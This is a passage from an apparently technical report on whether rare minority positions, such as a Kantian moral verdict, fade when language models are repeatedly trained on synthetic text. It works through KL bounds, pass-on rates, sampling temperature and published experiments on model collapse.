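If D is at most p/4, then √D is at most half of √p, so q is at least p/4 and the position keeps at least a quarter of its share. For the Kantian answer, an excess loss of at most 0.005 nats per choice guarantees a share of at least 0.5%. The inequality is loose, and solving the exact formula for D = 0.005 gives a minimum share of about 0.9%.

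In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar limit in a different way. They show that the fraction of human responses that a model makes at least N times less likely than it should is at most the KL divergence divided by ln(N/e). For a position found in 2% of human responses, this bound implies that a tenfold fall requires a divergence of at least 0.026 nats. The exact minimum is slightly higher, at 0.028 nats.

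### Measuring loss on the question itself

These guarantees are useful if someone measures loss on the moral question. Suppose a test set has 1,000 human verdicts on the murderer case, 20 of them Kantian. A model that matches the human shares has an average loss of 0.098 nats per verdict, while one that gives Kant's answer 0.2% of the time has a loss of 0.126. The sampling error in that difference is about 0.01, so the drop in Kantian answers would probably be detectable.

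The minimum loss is also easy to estimate here, because it depends only on how often people give each answer. For general text, nobody knows the minimum. Chen and colleagues note that KL divergence can't be estimated in general, because it depends on the true probabilities of human text. Researchers can extrapolate from the losses of models of different sizes, but the result depends on the formula they fit. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* reports a minimum of 1.42 ± 0.25 nats per token with one formula and 1.03 ± 0.087 with another.

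Applying the quarter-share guarantee to corpus-wide loss would require knowing the excess to within about 0.0000005 nats per token (0.005 divided by 10,000). The gap between the two fitted minimums is nearly 800,000 times as large. Even if the minimum were known, sampling error would be too large. The OpenEuroLLM study reports a sampling error of about 0.0006 nats for one model on a test set of 204,800 sequences. Reducing that to 0.0000005 nats by adding more text would take over a million times as many sequences.

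Splitting the loss by subject helps only a little. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for how well language models fit different kinds of text, covers 546 domains, but each is still much broader than one moral question.

Choosing texts on the right question isn't enough either if the loss is measured on every word in them. Suppose we sort essays by the side they take and compare only the shares of the two groups. This sorting can't increase the KL divergence, by the data processing inequality, which *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (2023) states for a broad class of divergences. The excess loss on whole essays is therefore at least D, so keeping it below 0.005 nats would protect the Kantian share. But in a 500-token essay, that limit allows an average of only 0.00001 nats of excess per token, including the tokens that concern style or grammar. Chen and colleagues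 prove that the divergence over a whole text can grow in proportion to its length, so a model could exceed this limit by a wide margin and still have the moral shares right.

It is better to measure loss where the text commits to a side. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, use a similar method on pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few "pivotal" tokens. They found that those tokens mattered more than others but rarely accounted for the whole difference in perplexity. On two grammar tasks, the pivotal tokens explained at most half of it. Someone writing about Kant may also reveal their side gradually, through framing and choice of examples, and then no single token would account for the full difference in loss.

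### Applying the guarantee for accumulated data

Barzilai and Shamir's theorem limits the KL divergence from the human distribution after any number of rounds of accumulation, provided their assumptions hold and each round has enough samples. By the square-root inequality, this also limits how far a position's share can move from its share in the human distribution. Applying the theorem to moral positions is an inference that does not appear in their paper.

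Let each sample be a text, and let s be the fraction of *all* human texts that take the Kantian side of this question. The position keeps at least a quarter of s if the divergence is at most s/4. Putting in Barzilai and Shamir's bound, with n texts per round, d parameters and a failure probability of δ, gives the condition

n · s ≥ 4C · ln(4d/δ)

The left side is the expected number of Kantian texts in the original human data. For a model with 100 million parameters and a 1% chance of failure, the right side is about 98 times C. If C were 1, about 100 texts would be enough, regardless of their share of the data or the number of rounds that followed.

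The KL bound gives a far better result than the bound on total variation distance. The total variation bound shrinks as one over the square root of n, so protecting a position that appears in one text in a million would require n on the order of a trillion. With the KL bound, n needs to be on the order of a million, again leaving out constants.

C is probably much larger than 1, because it grows as λ₀ shrinks, and λ₀ is probably tiny when some of the content appears only in rare texts. In the proof, the main term in the parameter error is divided by λ₀. Near the true parameters, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of that error, so C can grow like 1/λ₀². By this reasoning, which is also an inference, C could reach around a trillion if only one text in a million informs a parameter.

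The position may survive even if the guarantee is weak. Suppose a model has one parameter for the Kantian share and fits it to N human texts on the question. Its expected excess loss is about 1/(2N) when N is large, and Dey and Donoho's π²/6 result limits this to about 0.82/N after any number of rounds. With 1,000 texts, the limit is 0.0008 nats per choice. At that excess loss, the Kantian share is at least about 1.3% by the square-root inequality.

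A language model has no separate parameter for each moral question, and it may not fit rare text well even with plenty of data. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested this with artificial languages, where the true probability of every sequence was known. The models consistently gave rare sequences too little probability, even with more training data. Most of the missing probability went to sequences unlike those typical of the language, not to the most common ones. If something similar happens with moral text, a rare position could lose share without the majority view gaining much. The models were older and the languages artificial, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that a model can match the true distribution given enough data.

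### A test set with no Kantians

All the guarantees so far concern *expected* loss, but developers measure loss on a finite test set, which may contain no example of the rare position. A test set of 50 human verdicts on the murderer case has a 36% chance of containing no Kantian verdict.

On a test set with no examples of the rare position, a model's loss falls as the position disappears from its output. A model that gives the position its correct 2% share has a loss of 0.02 nats per verdict, because it keeps some probability for an answer the test set never contains. At a share of 0.2% the loss is 0.002, and at zero it is zero, though a single example of the position in the test set would make the loss infinite.

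Large test sets don't solve this for obscure questions. If one token in 100 million gives a verdict on the murderer case and 2% of those verdicts are Kantian, a test set would need about 5 billion tokens to contain one Kantian verdict on average.

The same thing can happen in training. In a model that only counts outcomes, a rare answer that is missing from the training set gets a probability of zero, and Chen and colleagues point out that this possibility makes the expected KL divergence infinite. They see this as a reason not to worry too much about KL, because the model is wrong only about rare responses, and those matter little to whether it can produce good answers after further training, which is what they care about. The error matters much more to someone who cares about the rare answer in particular, because the model will never give it.

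### Rare wordings and rare positions

One might object that average loss is very sensitive to rare content. A common token that the model predicts well has a loss near zero, while a surprising one can have a loss of 5 or 10 nats. In *When Mean CE Fails* (CE is cross-entropy, another name for test loss), Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 34 million parameters on TinyStories and found that nearly half of the test tokens had a loss below 0.5, while 6.5% had a loss above 5. Given the sizes of these groups, that 6.5% must account for at least 24% of the average.

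They then used this model as a teacher for new models of the same size. Some of these students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Others learned only from the teacher's most likely tokens, with their probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the stories from 1 to 5.

| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile of loss | Rating |
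|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.44 | 0.61 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.49 | 0.63 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 15 tokens | 1.57 | 0.60 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 tokens | 1.71 | 0.53 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The student that saw only five tokens became better at predicting typical words and much worse at predicting unusual ones. It had the lowest median loss in the group but also the highest mean loss. Its stories received higher ratings than those of the student that learned from all tokens, though its lead over the teacher was within the margin of error.

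In another experiment, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 120 invented facts. Between the fourth and twelfth passes over the data, mean loss on new phrasings of the questions rose by 60%, while accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. Most of the worst losses came from fill-in-the-blank phrasings, where the model tended to write a question mark instead of the answer. It could still answer other phrasings of questions about the same facts.

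*Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It says scores can stay stable while diversity shrinks because the most probable kinds of text dominate validation loss. Both can be right, because rare wordings affect mean loss much more than rare moral positions do. Unusual names and phrases are each rare, but together they make up several percent of tokens. When a model becomes ten times less likely to produce the right token, loss at that token rises by 2.3 nats. If this happened at 6.5% of tokens, mean loss would rise by 0.15 nats, which would be easy to notice. A Kantian verdict that becomes ten times less likely also adds 2.3 nats where it occurs. But with one verdict per 10,000 tokens and 2% of verdicts Kantian, it occurs once in 500,000 tokens, so mean loss rises by only about 0.000005 nats.

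The words that express a moral position may also be ordinary. *Imprinting* (2026) compares a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding version of the same Qwen model and finds that they diverge at only about 2% of positions in the text. For the harm-avoiding version, the differences were concentrated in function words, the grammatical words that appear in almost any text. A model could therefore change its moral outlook without becoming noticeably worse at predicting unusual vocabulary.

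Mean loss can also rise without any harm to a rare position. After "Lying to save a friend is morally", the word "wrong" may well be among the five most likely continuations even if its probability is only 2%. Training on only the top five tokens would then keep the Kantian answer, and rescaling their probabilities might slightly raise its share. Mean loss would still rise because other rare words were dropped.

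Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and the 95th percentile alongside the mean, but they prefer the mean when the aim is to match the whole distribution or give rare tokens the right probabilities. The extra figures don't help with a single rare position, because the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst losses are, and one token in 500,000 is far too few to shift the 95th percentile.

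Counting answers is much easier. If a developer asks a model about the murderer 1,000 times, it should give about 20 Kantian answers if their share is 2%, and about two if it is 0.2%. If the share is one in a million, even 100,000 answers would probably include none. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes a way to estimate probabilities this small by breaking a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplying their probabilities.

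## When does a minority share hold steady in a growing pool, and when does it shrink?

Whether a rare position keeps its share depends mostly on its *pass-on rate*, which is its share in a model's output divided by its share in that model's training data. At a pass-on rate of 1, a model gives the Kantian answer about the murderer as often as that answer appears in its training data. At 0.5, it gives the answer half as often.

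The share calculations below are this report's own, except those credited to a named study. They treat a language model as a device that counts the texts on one question and then generates new ones. The loop starts with N human texts on the question, drawn from a population in which a share p hold the minority position, and each model generates N more.

### When models copy shares exactly

Suppose every model has a pass-on rate of exactly 1, so only chance can change the share. Under replace, chance eventually eliminates every position but one, as in the counting version of the loop. Geneticists call this process the Wright–Fisher model and use it to describe how gene variants die out in a finite population. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares it to language models training on their own text.

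Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, derive an approximate formula for the chance that a position has disappeared by round k:

chance of extinction by round k ≈ e^(−2Np/k)

With 10,000 texts per round and a 2% position, the chance that the position has disappeared is about 2% by round 100 and reaches one half around round 580. The formula also worked for a small neural network that retrained on its own predictions. Over 100 chains of retraining, the network first lost one of its 30 possible outputs after about 311 rounds on average, and the spread of loss times closely matched the prediction. Suresh and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds around this formula and found that the bounds also held for models that count short sequences of words, which their theory does not cover.

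Larger batches slow the drift. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that a loop which discards old data can keep its error bounded if the number of samples per round grows faster than linearly. If each batch is twice as large as the last, for example, the variance of an estimated mean never exceeds twice its starting value.

Under accumulate, the batches can stay the same size. Let Sₜ be the position's share of the pool when the pool holds t batches. The next model generates a batch with a share of Sₜ + ε, where ε is sampling error that averages zero. That batch makes up 1/(t + 1) of the enlarged pool, so

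Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + ε/(t + 1)

The expected share therefore never changes. The variance of ε is Sₜ(1 − Sₜ)/N, which on average is at most p(1 − p)/N. Adding up the rounds gives the same sum of squares as in the regression argument:

variance of the share ≤ [p(1 − p)/N] · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≤ (π²/6) · p(1 − p)/N

For N = 10,000 and p = 0.02, the standard deviation of the position's share is at most 0.18 percentage points, however many rounds follow. A position that starts at 2% will very probably stay between 1.6% and 2.4%. The original human sample accounts for 61% of the limit on the variance.

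A much rarer position is less secure. If p = 0.0002, the human sample contains two such texts on average, and there is a 13.5% chance that it contains none. A counting model can then never recover the position, though a neural network might. There is also a 27% chance that the sample contains exactly one such text. That text stays in the pool forever, and some later model will probably copy it. The chance that none has done so after nine retrainings is about 6%. Under replace, the position has a 71% chance of being absent from the tenth dataset.

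*Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) proves a version of the accumulate result for all positions at once. If each estimate is the set of shares in the pool, and every batch has n samples, then the expected squared error, summed over all positions, is at most π²/6 · 1/n. This bound is a coarse guide to any one position. With 10,000 samples per batch it is 0.00016, and a position with a 1% share could vanish without exceeding it. The variance formula above is tighter because it depends on p.

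Training on a fixed-size sample of the pool adds another random draw in each round. In this counting model, the expected pool share still doesn't change, but the upper bound on its variance rises from about 1.6 · p(1 − p)/N to about 2.3 · p(1 − p)/N. For the 2% position, the standard deviation of the pool share stays below 0.22 percentage points. The position's share of each model's training sample varies somewhat more.

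If models accurately reproduce each position's share of the data, the accumulation results extend well to moral positions. Keeping the old data then protects a rare position, provided it appears a reasonable number of times in the human data.

### When each model halves the share

Now let the pass-on rate be ρ, and ignore chance. The new batch has a share of ρSₜ, so

Sₜ₊₁ = (t · Sₜ + ρ · Sₜ)/(t + 1) = Sₜ · (t + ρ)/(t + 1)

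With ρ = 0.5, the second batch lowers the pool share to 75% of its original value, the third to 62.5%, and the fourth to about 55%. After nine retrainings, when the pool holds ten batches, the share is about 35% of the original. Under replace it would be 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%. Here is the same calculation for other pass-on rates, with each share as a percentage of the original.

| Pass-on rate | Accumulate, 10 batches | Accumulate, 100 batches | Replace, after nine retrainings |
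|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98% | 96% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 66% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 1.7% | 0.0000001% |
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0 |

Under accumulate, the share declines as a power law. In a pool of n batches, it is close to p · n^(ρ−1) divided by a constant between 0.88 and 1. For the share to halve, the pool has to become four times as large at a pass-on rate of 0.5, and about a thousand times as large at 0.9. Keeping old data turns an exponential decline into a much slower one, but the share still approaches zero.

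The bottom row shows the worst case for a single position, in which models never express it and only the human texts keep it in the pool.

A minority position is rarer in what people read than in the pool, because the latest model halves its share again. A position that starts at 2% makes up about 0.7% of the pool after nine retrainings, and the tenth model gives the Kantian answer only about 0.35% of the time.

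This decline would barely change average test loss. Suppose, as before, that one token in 10,000 settles a choice with a 2% minority answer. Once the minority share of the pool has fallen to 35% of its original level, a model that matches the pool has an excess loss of about 0.008 nats per choice, or 0.0000008 nats per token. If the halving happens during training rather than sampling, the model gives the minority answer a lower probability, and the excess loss is 0.0000018 nats per token. After that, each tenfold increase in the pool's size adds at most another 0.0000023. The accumulation experiments on children's stories report losses to two decimal places, so a ten-round experiment of that kind would show no change.

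### How sampling lowers the pass-on rate

Test loss scores a model's probabilities at a temperature of 1, but people often generate text at lower temperatures. For a choice that a single token settles, sampling at temperature T turns a share of p into

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

This lowers the pass-on rate of any minority answer in a two-way choice, and rarer answers lose more.

| Temperature | Pass-on rate of a 2% answer | Pass-on rate of a 0.2% answer |
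|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The pass-on rate therefore falls as the position becomes rarer, so the position's share shrinks faster than it would at a fixed rate. At a temperature of 0.7, nine retrainings under accumulate reduce an answer's share of the pool from 2% to about 0.3%, and the tenth model gives that answer about once in 4,000 answers. Under replace, the temperatures multiply, so nine rounds at 0.9 have the same effect as one round at 0.39 and leave about four such answers in 100,000.

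Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, applied the same formula to a process that moves between ten states with fixed probabilities. The learned process drifted toward always taking the same step from each state, even though data accumulated over 5,000 rounds of sampling at a temperature of 0.7. They also trained a small neural language model on two Agatha Christie novels and one by Anthony Trollope. When data accumulated, the model's loss on other books rose by 0.0087 nats per round at a temperature of 0.7, but by only about 0.0001 at a temperature of 1.

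That is an important qualification to the arithmetic above, because low temperature favors likely words throughout the text, which can raise average loss but doesn't always. In the children's-story experiment, sampling at 0.3 raised the fourth model's loss by only 0.01, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and more uniform than three novels. A pass-on rate that is low only for a few moral positions would affect average loss far less than low temperature did in either experiment.

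Truncated sampling can cut a rare token's probability to zero, whereas low temperature always leaves it some. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives as 0.9 to 0.95. If other answers account for 98% of the probability, a top-p threshold of 0.95 removes a 2% answer, so its pass-on rate is 0.

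Temperature and nucleus sampling can also combine to remove a rare option. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives a toy example in which an English sentence could continue with "fox", "dog", "cube" or the Chinese word for fox. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 pushes the Chinese word out of the nucleus, so the model can't produce it. This is useful here because the Chinese word would be a mistake, but the same procedure could remove a minority opinion that is just as improbable.

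How well a moral position keeps its share depends partly on whether the text commits to it in one word or over several choices. Suppose a model reaches the Kantian conclusion through two successive two-way choices, each with a probability of about 14%, for a combined 2%. A top-p threshold of 0.95 keeps both options at each step, so the pass-on rate is 1. If the same 2% rests on a single word, the threshold removes it and the rate is 0. The difference is smaller with temperature sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, the pass-on rate is about 0.25 for the two-step route and 0.19 for the single word.

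*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) compared sampling methods on two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Under replace, each model learned to continue passages from Wikipedia. These are the results for SmolLM2. A higher diversity score means less repetition within a text, and human text scores 88.8.

| Sampling method | Perplexity, first model | Perplexity, tenth model | Diversity, first model | Diversity, tenth model |
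|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified probabilities | 13.4 | 14.8 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 13.4 | 19.0 | 82.6 | 57.4 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 13.4 | 21.8 | 87.4 | 47.4 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 13.4 | 23.7 | 83.0 | 24.4 |

A temperature of 0.9 did the most damage of the four, even though it seems like a small change. But unmodified sampling is not always safest. For GPT-2, it gave the worst final perplexity of these methods and produced text that was more varied than human writing but no longer resembled it. A weak model assigns some probability to nonsense, and truncation keeps most of that nonsense out of the next round's data.

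### What happens to the tail as a whole

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) models data as a long list of items in which the item at rank i appears in proportion to i^(−β), a pattern that word frequencies roughly follow. A finite training sample includes only the items down to some rank k, and top-k or top-p sampling also cuts off the end of the list. A temperature T below 1 instead raises the exponent from β to β/T. With β = 1.5 and T = 0.7, the item at rank 100 becomes about 19 times rarer relative to the top item.

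They prove that if the synthetic data contain only the k most common items, a new model's error stops improving after about k^β examples, because further examples only repeat those items. Mixing in a fraction π of human data ends this plateau, but only after about k^β/π examples, because the synthetic texts dilute the human examples that contain the missing items. For β = 1.5, k = 100 and 1% human data, the plateau starts at about 1,000 examples and ends at about 100,000, ignoring constant factors. After that, the error falls at the same rate as it would with the human examples alone.

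In the version with the cleanest recovery, though, every item has one correct answer, and a model learns it from seeing the item once. Dilution then slows learning but does no lasting harm. Moral questions have competing answers, and the synthetic texts keep supplying the majority one. A few human texts may be enough for a model to learn Kant's position, but they don't restore the position's share. The theorem is therefore better evidence that a model could still defend the position on request than that it would present it unprompted.

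### Feedback in image labels and text

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a pool of training data that grows each round by m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. Their example is a set of indistinguishable pictures of health workers, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors. A model that always picks the most likely label labels everyone a nurse, while one that samples labels in proportion to the training data still labels a third of them doctors.

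Their theorem covers any statistic of the labels, such as the share that say "doctor". Suppose that, whatever the labels in the training data, the model's output differs from them on this statistic by at most δ on average, and that this error doesn't grow as the dataset does. Then the output never drifts from the original human value by more than

[(m + k)/m] · δ

If four fifths of the new examples come from models, the position's share can fall by at most 5δ. For a 2% position with a pass-on rate of 0.9, δ is 0.2 percentage points, so the position keeps at least 1%. With a pass-on rate of 0.5, δ is 1 percentage point and the limit is 5 points, which is more than the position's entire share, so the position could disappear. Without any fresh human examples, the simplified limit is infinite.

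Three experiments followed the theory fairly well. In one, half the images showed dogs and the other half showed nine other kinds of object. When models supplied 80% of new labels, the share of images the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, while overall accuracy improved by 1.6 points. The rise was larger when each model trained on a fixed-size sample of the pool, because the models then didn't improve as the pool grew.

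The second experiment used photographs of activities in which 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of these people as women, so the label "man" had a pass-on rate of about a third. After 16 rounds, the model labelled 97% as women when four fifths of the new labels were its own, and 95% when half were. A constant pass-on rate of a third would have left men with about 5% and 7% of the labels, instead of the 3% and 5% observed, so the rate probably fell as the label became rarer, as it does at low temperatures. For activities with mostly men, the bias towards labelling people as men grew.

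The last experiment is closest to the moral case. GPT-2 completed sentences from a dataset in which a classifier judged a minority of the completions, 23%, toxic. The first model's completions were 14.5% toxic, a pass-on rate of 0.63, and models wrote 80% of each new batch. If that rate stayed fixed, the arithmetic above predicts that the toxic share would fall to about 10% after 13 rounds. It fell to 11.5% with beam search and stayed at 14.5% with top-p sampling. Taori and Hashimoto explain that later models trained on more data and reproduced its toxicity more faithfully, which offset some of the feedback. The pass-on rate can therefore rise with the amount of data, so a position that one model under-produces will not necessarily keep shrinking.

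Overfitting the model by training it for five times as long also made beam search more stable. The feedback had filled texts with quotation marks, and overfitting cut the final average from 5.7 per text to 0.8, much closer to the average in the sampled text. But the model became much worse by the usual measure, with perplexity on held-out text rising from 32 to 599.

### How much fresh human writing is enough?

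People go on writing, and some of them will go on defending Kant. Suppose a fraction f of each new batch is fresh human text in which the position has its original share p, and models write the rest with a pass-on rate of ρ. The pool share stops falling when new batches contain the position as often as the pool does, that is, when S = f·p + (1 − f)·ρ·S. Solving for S gives

S/p = f / [1 − (1 − f)ρ]

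| Pass-on rate | f = 50% | f = 10% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2% |

A constant stream of human text therefore keeps the position's share above a minimum, but that minimum can be low. If the pass-on rate is below 1 and the human fraction of new text shrinks toward zero, the minimum also shrinks toward zero.

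The top row agrees with published theory. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that with exact fitting, any source of fresh data, however small, keeps the long-run average at the true distribution, although individual rounds are noisier than real samples would be. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, calculates how much variety (the chance that two random samples differ) survives when each model trains on the last model's output plus m fresh human samples. When m is a small part of the training set, the surviving fraction is about 2m/(2m + 1), so one fresh sample per round preserves two thirds of the original variety and ten preserve 95%. This fraction doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so Gilestro concludes that the *number* of human samples matters rather than their proportion.

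That conclusion depends on models copying faithfully. In the table, ten human texts out of 200 would be f = 5%, and a position with a pass-on rate of 0.5 would keep about 10% of its share. With ten out of two million, it would keep only about 0.001%. When models consistently underproduce a position, its survival therefore depends on the proportion of human texts in the pool, rather than on their number, as it does when the threat is chance loss. Gilestro's own trained networks did not copy faithfully. Two sequence models spread probability onto items they had never seen, while an image model concentrated on common ones and needed about 10% real data where the theory called for 5%. A pass-on rate below 1 can therefore arise in training, before anyone chooses a temperature.

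Even with faithful copying, preserving a single rare position takes more fresh human text than preserving overall variety. If a position appears in 0.02% of human texts on a question, each round needs about 5,000 new human texts *on that question* for even a 63% chance of including it. Human text on other subjects helps little. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics, using all the real data on one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten preserved 7%.

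Developers may also not know which texts people wrote. Kanabar and Gastpar study how well any method could recover the true shares from an unlabelled pool if it knows only the fraction α of each batch that is human. If α stays above a fixed level, missing labels increase the error by at most a constant factor, and the estimates keep improving as human text arrives. If α shrinks toward zero, the error can become arbitrarily many times larger than it would be with labels.

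An unlabelled batch mostly repeats the previous estimate. If a fraction α of its n texts are human, the batch reflects only α times any difference between the true share and that estimate, but has the sampling noise of all n texts. It therefore carries about as much information as nα² labelled human texts, instead of nα. In a batch of 10,000 texts that is 1% human, the 100 unlabelled human texts are about as informative as a single labelled human text, ignoring constants. In an example equivalent to one from Kanabar and Gastpar, fresh human text grows in proportion to the round number t and synthetic text grows as t^1.5. The ratio of the error without labels to the error with them then grows like √t.

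These results assume that synthetic texts are faithful samples from the last estimate. If models instead halve the share of a position such as Kantianism, a developer whose pool doesn't label texts as human or synthetic can't tell whether Kantian essays are scarcer because models under-produce them or because fewer people now hold the view. With labels, the developer could count the human-written Kantian essays.

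## Have experiments seen rare content fade behind healthy average scores?

In theory, a rare position can become less common with no visible change in average loss. Experiments on stories, pictures and biographies come close to showing this. In several of them, a model's output became less varied or more skewed while a commonly used score held steady. But most of these experiments measured rare content only indirectly, such as through overall variety, and none of the language experiments trained on a growing pool of old and new text.

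### Entropy falls before perplexity rises

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, repeatedly retrained a small language model on TinyStories, the same children's stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues used, and tracked its perplexity on held-out text. Zhang also tracked *predictive entropy*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ q(w) · log q(w)

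Here q(w) is the probability of token w, and Zhang averaged the entropy H over 2,000 fixed prompts. Entropy is zero when the model gives all the probability to one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

The synthetic share of the training data rose from 25% in round 1 to 100% in round 4, then stayed there. Zhang counted entropy as contracted once it fell below half its starting value, and used a measure of change in the model's internal representations as a backup in ambiguous cases. Zhang counted collapse as visible once perplexity exceeded five times its lowest value so far and never recovered. Over five runs with different random seeds, entropy contracted in round 4 and collapse became visible in round 6, at the median.

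This two-round warning period depends on the thresholds, since a fivefold rise in perplexity is a much stricter threshold than a halving of entropy. Round 4 was also the first round with no real text, so the contraction may only reflect the loss of human data. Zhang reports that contraction came first in all five runs, but the published quartiles (rounds 4 and 6 for contraction, 6 and 6 for visible collapse) are possible only if at least one run had no warning period. No run collapsed when real stories made up half the data in every round after the first model.

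Zhang then repeated the experiment with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and added a version in which 10% of the training data was always real.

| Round | Entropy, standard loop | Perplexity, standard loop | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity, 10% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
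| 5 | 1.05 | 74.7 | 1.79 | 33.6 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the standard loop, entropy had fallen by 39% at round 3, while perplexity was still better than at the start. By round 5, perplexity was more than twice its starting value, so the fall in entropy was an early sign of trouble in this case.

The version with 10% real text is more relevant to whether rare content can fade behind a healthy score. After ten rounds, its perplexity was slightly better than at the start, 29.7 against 30.9, while its entropy was more than a third lower. The whole drop in entropy came in the first two rounds, though, and entropy then recovered gradually over the next eight. Perplexity also improved after peaking in round 3. Zhang's table gives one value per round, with no spread across repeated runs.

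### Why lower entropy doesn't prove a loss of rare content

Suppose a question has three possible answers, and a model gives them 60%, 38% and 2% of the time. The entropy is 0.75 nats. If the shares change to 90%, 8% and 2%, entropy halves to 0.38, but the model still gives the rarest answer as often as before. If they then change to 80%, 20% and 0%, entropy rises to 0.50 even though the rarest answer has disappeared.

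Entropy is also an average over many tokens, so, like average loss, it can hide the disappearance of a rare answer. If one token in 10,000 settles the choice between a majority answer and a 2% minority answer, losing the minority answer lowers average entropy by only about 0.00001 nats. GPT-2's entropy fell by 1.27 nats with 10% real text, so its predictions became more concentrated across a large part of the text. That figure doesn't show whether any particular rare answer survived.

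There is still some reason to suspect that rare answers faded. The TinyStories runs sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p threshold of 0.9, and both settings make an unlikely answer less likely to be passed on. If the GPT-2 runs used the same settings, the sampling that lowered entropy probably also reduced the share of rare answers.

High entropy doesn't show that rare content has survived either, because a model's output can stay varied while nonsense replaces unusual human writing. This happened with GPT-2 when Drayson and colleagues sampled from its unmodified probabilities.

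A direct test would count rare content. Zhang defines one such measure, the proportion of tokens that belong to the rarest tenth of word types in the training data. The tables for the language experiments report entropy and perplexity instead.

### Fifty rounds without narrowing

Another experiment with 10% real text had a more encouraging result. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT model for 50 rounds on about a million tokens per round. When all the training text after the start was synthetic, the variety of the output fell almost to zero and held-out perplexity worsened. When 10% was real Wikipedia text, perplexity kept improving. Output entropy and the proportion of distinct short word sequences also stayed close to their levels in a model trained only on real text.

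The real text was new in every round, so the model in the 10% version trained on about 100,000 new tokens of human writing each time, or about five million in total. That would help explain why its perplexity kept falling. Wang and colleagues also measured the entropy of generated text, whereas Zhang measured the entropy of predictions on fixed prompts. The experiments differ in so many ways that it isn't clear why entropy fell in one and held in the other. Neither experiment tested whether rare facts or opinions survived. A model could lose one opinion and still produce many distinct word sequences by phrasing the rest in many ways.

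Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem for data that truly accumulate. Each round adds fresh real text as a fraction α of the new data, the latest model generates the rest, and the next model trains on everything so far. Let r measure how fast the model would learn from real data alone, so that its distance from the human distribution after n samples is at most a constant times n^(−r). After t rounds of the loop, and ignoring logarithms, the distance is then at most a constant times

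t^(−min(r, α))

The theorem covers total variation distance, so it also limits the error in any position's share, but this limit can shrink very slowly. If α is 10% and r is larger, halving the limit takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Wang and colleagues add that likelihood-based methods, which include ordinary language-model training, do not directly satisfy their assumptions.

They confirmed the predicted rates in 2,000-round simulations that did accumulate data. The target was a mixture of two bell curves weighted 35% and 65%, so it had no rare component to lose.

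### Bags that no longer look like typical bags

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), whose lead author is a different Zhang, directly tracked a minority category of images in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, to train image generators on a mixture of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the minority and no labels to distinguish the two.

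Each training set had 128 images, a fixed number of them real. In the main example, 72 were fresh real images, and the previous model generated the other 56. The next model trained from scratch on this set, and the loop ran for six rounds. The training sets did not accumulate images from earlier rounds.

The generator represented each image as eight numbers. In one version of the loop, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to these numbers before the generated images went back into training. A separate classifier then counted the bags in the output and scored each one. The researchers called a bag typical if it scored at least as high as the median real bag. Bags made up 20% of the real images, and typical bags about 10%.

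After six rounds with noise, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags. But the share of typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference value, compared with 82% without noise.

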